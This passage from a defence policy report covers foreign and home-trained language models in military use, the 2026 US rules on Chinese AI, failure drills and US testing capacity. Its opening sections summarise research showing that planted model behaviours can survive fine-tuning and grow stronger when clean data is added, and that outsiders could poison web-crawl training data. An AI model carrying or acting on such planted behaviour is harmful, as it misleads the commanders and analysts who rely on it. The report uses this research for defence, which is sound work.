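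Fine-tuning can improve how well the model handles the local language and equipment, and it may reduce slant, but it does not reliably remove planted behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a planted behaviour appeared in 0.2% of test cases after a small model's initial training, even with 32 attempts at each. It appeared in 20–24% after the later training stages that turn such a model into a useful assistant. This was a single training run, but it is a good reason to test the model again after fine-tuning, even if the base model looked clean.

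The headquarters' own training examples can also cause problems. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes small models with a harmless planted habit of answering anyone called Michael in German. Adding clean examples to the fine-tuning data could strengthen the habit, although when there were few planted examples, adding a very large number of clean ones weakened it again. Engineers who suspect a batch of data should therefore remove it rather than dilute it with clean examples.

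The last measure is to restrict what the model can reach, which limits the damage whether or not anyone has found a fault. The hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation could do harm because they had email, downloads and login details. At the headquarters, the model only has to read one report and return one summary, so it needs no internet connection, no other software and no access to yesterday's reports. If the server tries to open a connection, the network equipment blocks and records the attempt, so the restriction also gives warning of a fault.

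The summaries can be misleading even if the log is empty. A model with no tools can still leave out the sentence about a bridge, and an analyst who spends four minutes checking the summary may not notice. The headquarters could therefore reasonably use a Chinese model for supply reports, with spot checks against the originals, but should keep it away from targeting and from any agent that can change other systems.

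### Is a home-trained model safe?

Training a model at home removes the foreign maker's influence, but much of the training text will still come from the same public web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large public training collection, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. The paper estimates that outsiders could get their own text into about 0.13% of the archive's documents, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). Specialised military models have similar sources. For example, Maathuis and Cools list malware samples from VirusTotal, a widely shared collection, among the data used for cyber defences.

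A "national" model may also have a foreign base. A company can download Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, fine-tune it on local newspapers and present it as domestic. Anything planted in the base model could survive the fine-tuning. A company that only fine-tuned someone else's model won't have the records of its initial training, such as the list of data, the computing logs and the intermediate versions, so a ministry can check a model's origin by asking for them.

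Even in the United States it is hard to define a domestic model. The law firm Baker Botts describes a typical American system as having training data labelled in Kenya, open-source components from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. Of these, the labels can affect the model's behaviour most directly, because whoever writes them teaches the model what counts as a correct answer. The main risk with foreign chips is that the supply could be interrupted. In *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question*, the former British officer Maclaren advises allied forces to keep buying American chips and to concentrate their own efforts on integration, applications and control of data.

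Training a model at home still has an advantage if the state keeps the training data. When someone discovers a corrupted document, engineers can search the data for it, remove it and retrain the model. A headquarters can't do that with a downloaded model, because it has the parameters but not the training data. A state that can afford only one training run gets little practical benefit from this advantage.

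### Current rules on foreign models

The main American rule is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It required the defence secretary to have AI made by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or related firms removed from the US Defense Department's systems within 30 days. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the department either. For other AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the secretary only has to "consider" similar guidance, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research, testing, counterterrorism or mission-critical functions.

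Under the act's wording, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are banned only if the secretary issues that guidance, but some summaries make the ban sound broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as covering systems from all four countries, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes it similarly. Freshfields also notes that the ban extends to "successor" AI, a term that could be hard to interpret. The act ties the term to AI that DeepSeek or a related firm developed, so it is unclear whether a European company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model counts.

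A second restriction applies to companies rather than models. In June 2026 the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies grew to 188 and included Alibaba and Baidu, and a ban on direct contracts with listed companies took effect on 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A Defense Department memo in July told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all but one purpose. Downloading Alibaba's Qwen for free requires no contract, so this ban alone probably doesn't prevent it.

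Other parts of the 2026 act come closer to addressing the technical problem. They require a security policy that deals with data poisoning, a team to set standards for assessing models, and a task force to build isolated environments for testing them.

Civilian procurement shows how hard a complete ban on foreign AI would be. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, first drafted a contract clause that allowed only AI systems "developed and produced in the United States" (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Under the revised draft, contractors would only have to maximise their use of American language models, and incidental foreign components are treated separately (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*).

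In February 2025, Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from official systems and devices, and South Korea's defence ministry blocked access to DeepSeek on its internet-connected work computers. Both governments were mainly worried about data reaching the company through its online service. The Korean block does not affect a copy of the model running on a closed network, and it is unclear whether the Australian order covers such a copy.

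None of these measures would clearly stop a supplier from fine-tuning another Chinese model, giving it a European name and selling it to the headquarters. The contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose the base model and any other models whose answers were used for training, and to pay for a replacement if the disclosure is false.

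## Checking whether a force is ready

A force can have good contracts, careful test reports and clear rules on overriding its systems, and still be unable to act on any of them in time. An inspector can check this by causing a failure on purpose and timing how long people take to respond. A force will seldom publish the results, because an enemy could use them to find its weakest points, but members of a parliament can ask for the results in a closed session and compare them from year to year.

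### Seven things to measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | How a force can flatter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first planted error until someone reports that the model is at fault | Warn the crew about the drill |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | Share of planted errors that reviewers refuse, alongside the share of correct recommendations they refuse | Refuse nearly everything |
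| Time to stop | From the order until the last copy of the system has stopped | Ignore the drone that was out of range |
| Time to switch to the fallback | From the order until the fallback produces usable work | Stop the clock when someone announces the switch |
| Time to retrain | From the decision until a new version exists, including collecting and labelling | Use images that someone labelled beforehand |
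| Time to verify | From the new version until testers accept or reject it | Drop the slow tests |
| Performance without the AI | Share of normal work the force still does, and for how many days | Pick a quiet day and finish by evening |

The commander has to set a limit for each quantity before the drill. Taking twenty minutes to stop a recognition model is tolerable if an analyst checks every box, but the air-defence crew at the airfield had 25 seconds. One drill can't measure a rejection rate precisely. If reviewers refuse 18 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 68% to 99%, so inspectors should combine the results of several drills.

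### A drill with two failures

Suppose inspectors visit the brigade from the earlier examples. At six on a Monday morning, they cut its access to the foreign-hosted model that plans its drone flights and tell the staff that the supplier has withdrawn the model. They have also parked 20 farm trailers in the fields as decoys, each loaded with drainpipes and a small stove. The recognition model was not trained on decoys like these and marks all 20 as launchers.

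The analysts reject 18. After three hours, one of them reports that the model is at fault, and the commander orders it switched off. The last drone stops using it 20 minutes later. Rolling back to an older version wouldn't help, because none of them was trained on the decoy either.

On a normal day the brigade makes 300 flights of two hours each, which gives it 25 video feeds around the clock. The commander has decided that it needs at least ten. It has a fallback for each model, and each fallback passed a drill of its own earlier in the year:

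- Without the recognition model, people watch the video. A feed takes two analysts, working 12 hours each. The brigade's 14 analysts and six reservists can watch ten feeds.
- Without the planning model, a planner needs 30 minutes for each flight and can plan 24 in a 12-hour day, enough for two feeds. The brigade's two planners and three of the reservists can supply ten feeds.

Both plans use the same reservists. Nobody had noticed, because nobody had tried both at once.

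feeds = the smaller of (people watching ÷ 2) and (people planning × 2)

| Where the six reservists work | Feeds people can watch | Feeds planners can supply | Feeds the brigade gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six watch | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Four watch, two plan | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Three watch, three plan | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| All six plan | 7 | 16 | 7 |

On Monday all six go to the screens. Planners supply only four feeds, so 12 of the 20 people there have nothing to watch. Five hours pass before someone works this out and moves two of them. The brigade then has eight feeds, about a third of normal and two fewer than it needs.

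The fallback also has to last the six days that retraining takes: 12 hours to collect images, five days for one person to label 3,600 of them at a minute each, and 12 hours to train. Only one person is labelling because two of the brigade's normal three labellers are among the 14 analysts now watching video.

time on the fallback = retrain + test + approve + distribute

The total is 144 + 16 + 4 + 12 = 176 hours, or seven days and eight hours. The inspectors have hidden real vehicles along the drones' routes to test how well tired analysts search. The analysts find most of the vehicles through the fifth day but miss more than half on the sixth. So for the last 56 hours, the brigade has no working model and its analysts can't adequately replace it.

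The brigade can fix this without losing any feeds. If the two labellers go back to labelling, that step takes two days instead of five and the total falls to 104 hours, 16 hours less than the analysts can last. The 16 people still at the screens can watch eight feeds, and with two reservists planning, the planners could supply only eight anyway. To reach ten feeds, the brigade would need 20 people watching and five planning, five more than it has.

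Most other improvements would have made no difference. If the brigade's computers had trained the model in two hours instead of 12, it would still have needed the fallback for 166 hours, and the fallback lasts only 120. Stopping the model twice as fast would have saved ten minutes. An inspector should report the step that failed rather than an average of the seven results, which would have been respectable because the brigade was quick to notice, stop and test.

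### What real exercises have shown

In July 2026 the US Army accidentally learned how some of its units manage without AI. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand tested more than 90 technologies in the Mojave Desert, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The temperature approached 43°C. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, recounts that servers overheated, batteries died and would not recharge, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. Drones flew for half the planned time, without AI assistance.

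The breakdowns during the exercise were unplanned, so nobody had set limits or planted errors, and there seem to be no public figures for how much of their normal work the troops still did. Heat disabled the servers and also grounded the drones that people would have flown by hand. A fallback that depends on the same batteries may therefore fail together with the AI, and a tabletop review could miss this weakness.

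Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reports that the Army is also putting renewed emphasis on basic soldiering skills for battlefields without GPS or radio. Map and compass skills are a sound fallback for navigation, but they can't replace a recognition model.

Two published cases come close to a drill with false outputs: the West Point experiment and the exercise in which Marines somersaulted past a surveillance system. Neither measured the full time from the first error to a verified repair. Forces may run such drills in secret and have good reason to hide the details, but a parliament should at least know how many took place and how many units passed.

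### Who does the checking in the United States

The US is the best-documented case, largely because its auditors publish so much. The Defense Department's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. NPR reports that the division received authority for ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Its parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told auditors it was unlikely to fill the rest while restructuring. Kane and Chaudhry write that the division began building clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

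Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises other findings from the same GAO audit. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The Marine Corps said the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the targeting happens.

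Some of GAO's findings are encouraging. Nine of the ten organisations it surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so, and six of ten project officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. GAO acknowledges that ten projects out of 378 can't represent the whole department.

The office has also moved down the hierarchy. According to GAO, its chief reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and has since reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also receives the monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, so the official who hears concerns about a model is now also responsible for deploying AI quickly.

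Cuts to the operational test office went deeper. Military Times reports that Hegseth reduced it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and that it later recovered to 45. (GAO's breakdown by area adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, perhaps because it leaves out units that no longer exist.) One of the two directorates that the office abolished had handled emerging technologies. The areas have recovered unevenly:

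| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Based on these GAO figures, a cyber detector is more likely to get independent scrutiny than a brigade's recognition model. Congress has protected some of the cyber work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 forbids the secretary to eliminate certain cyber assessment teams and red teams without first giving Congress a certification.

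The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing or merged, and the department had cancelled others, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that each of them now covered more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare. GAO concluded that this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify any such weapon, although an office with fewer testers is also less likely to find one.

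In August 2026, members of both armed services committees sent Hegseth 26 questions in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They asked what analysis was behind the cuts, how the testing office chooses programmes to oversee, and why all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. These are sensible questions about the testers. To learn about the AI itself, a committee could also ask for the seven quantities above and the latest drill results for each major system.

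### New bodies and their deadlines

Congress also ordered the department to set up three bodies. The dates below come from *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence act.

| Body | Task | Deadline to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI | 1 April 2026 |
| Task force on sandboxes | Isolated environments for training and testing | 1 April 2026 |
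| Cross-functional team | A standard way to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed all three deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues are more cautious about the steering committee: they had found no public sign of it by 30 June, but the law doesn't require the department to announce it. The department appears not to have announced any of the three by early December.

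The work is slow even if it stays on schedule. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would release six between June 2026, when the team was due to start, and January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The department would not have to assess a targeting tool with 300 users, even if it influenced many strikes.

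The department also does little to share what individual programmes learn. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, for example on data rights or testing terms. One programme may therefore sign away its rights to the recordings it needs for retraining, even after another has learned how to keep them. The department agreed to start collecting these lessons systematically.

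### The department's replies and its case for speed

The department also accepted both recommendations in the October report, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. GAO told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay proves little, but the posts are expected to stay empty, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

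Hegseth's memo on the test office projected savings of $300 million a year and greater efficiency. Congress had asked for a report on the memo's effects within 60 days of passing a spending law for 2026, but the test office had not delivered it by May.

Hegseth argues more broadly that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In January he described military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater threat than imperfect alignment, and complained of committees that take months or years. He has a point, because a brigade that waits a year for a better model keeps fighting with one it knows is wrong, and soldiers may die from that just as they may from a bad update.

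But the argument supports removing steps that take a long time and catch few problems, and testing isn't always one of them. In the brigade's original retraining cycle, approval took 72 of the 192 hours and testing took 16. With fewer testers, each new version may also wait longer to be tested. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators tend to bypass tools they don't trust, so a model delivered within 30 days without a record of its failures may go unused. They would speed up security approvals and keep a separate check of performance, which seems the better way to save time.

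### Who may give the order

| Order | Who can usually give it | What often remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The operator, or the commander using the system | Who can withdraw a faulty model from every unit at once |
| Retraining | The office that manages the programme, through the supplier | Whether a unit in the field can demand it, and by when |
| Return to service | Three senior officials, for autonomous weapons that need their approval again after a change; otherwise a commander or the programme office | Who decides when the commander and the testers disagree |

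The House draft of the next defence act would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force with AI-enabled systems. That would help with overrides, but Basumallik and colleagues mention no similar clause for retraining or return to service. The brigade in the drill needed an override order on the day it switched the model off, and an order for retraining or return to service about a week later.

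The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring all three orders under one commander. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army, Navy and other services normally buy equipment and train people, while commands use them in operations. The new command would do some of both, with money and decisions closer to front-line units. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, expects the command to change how the Pentagon tests and buys drones.

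A commander with such powers could order a retraining, pay for it, and approve the result within hours. But that commander would be judging the new version while wanting the drones back in the air. The command therefore needs a tester who can refuse a release and whose career does not depend on the commander. The operational test office was designed to be independent in this way, but it now has 45 posts to cover everything from ships to satellites.

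Much about the command is still undecided. Under a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, the project team must discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and propose a commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress passes no law, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The milestones Vincent lists do not settle who would order a retraining or return a system to service. The services are also creating career fields for robotics, which could eventually supply labellers and testers if those jobs are included.

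### Comparison with Ukraine

Hegseth named Ukraine as the model for the command, praising its ability to adapt. Ukrainian soldiers have often gone directly to software developers, such as the volunteers who retrained a recognition model for them in 2022. They can also launch a drone in under a minute, whereas an American crew in the Mojave needed ten minutes to launch one of similar size once its battery was finally charged.

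CSIS's figures for how often Ukrainian drone strikes succeed with and without autonomous guidance also come close to measuring performance without AI. They are based on interviews rather than drills, but a commander can use them to estimate roughly how far the success rate would fall without the guidance and how much of that loss good pilots could make up.

An inspector who ran the farm trailer test in Ukraine and the United States would probably find that Ukrainian units retrain faster. They might do worse on verification, which was the weak point of the improvised updates in 2022. American units have more detailed test rules and auditors who publish what is missing, but a brigade commander may have to wait for a programme office and a supplier before anyone starts labelling images for retraining.
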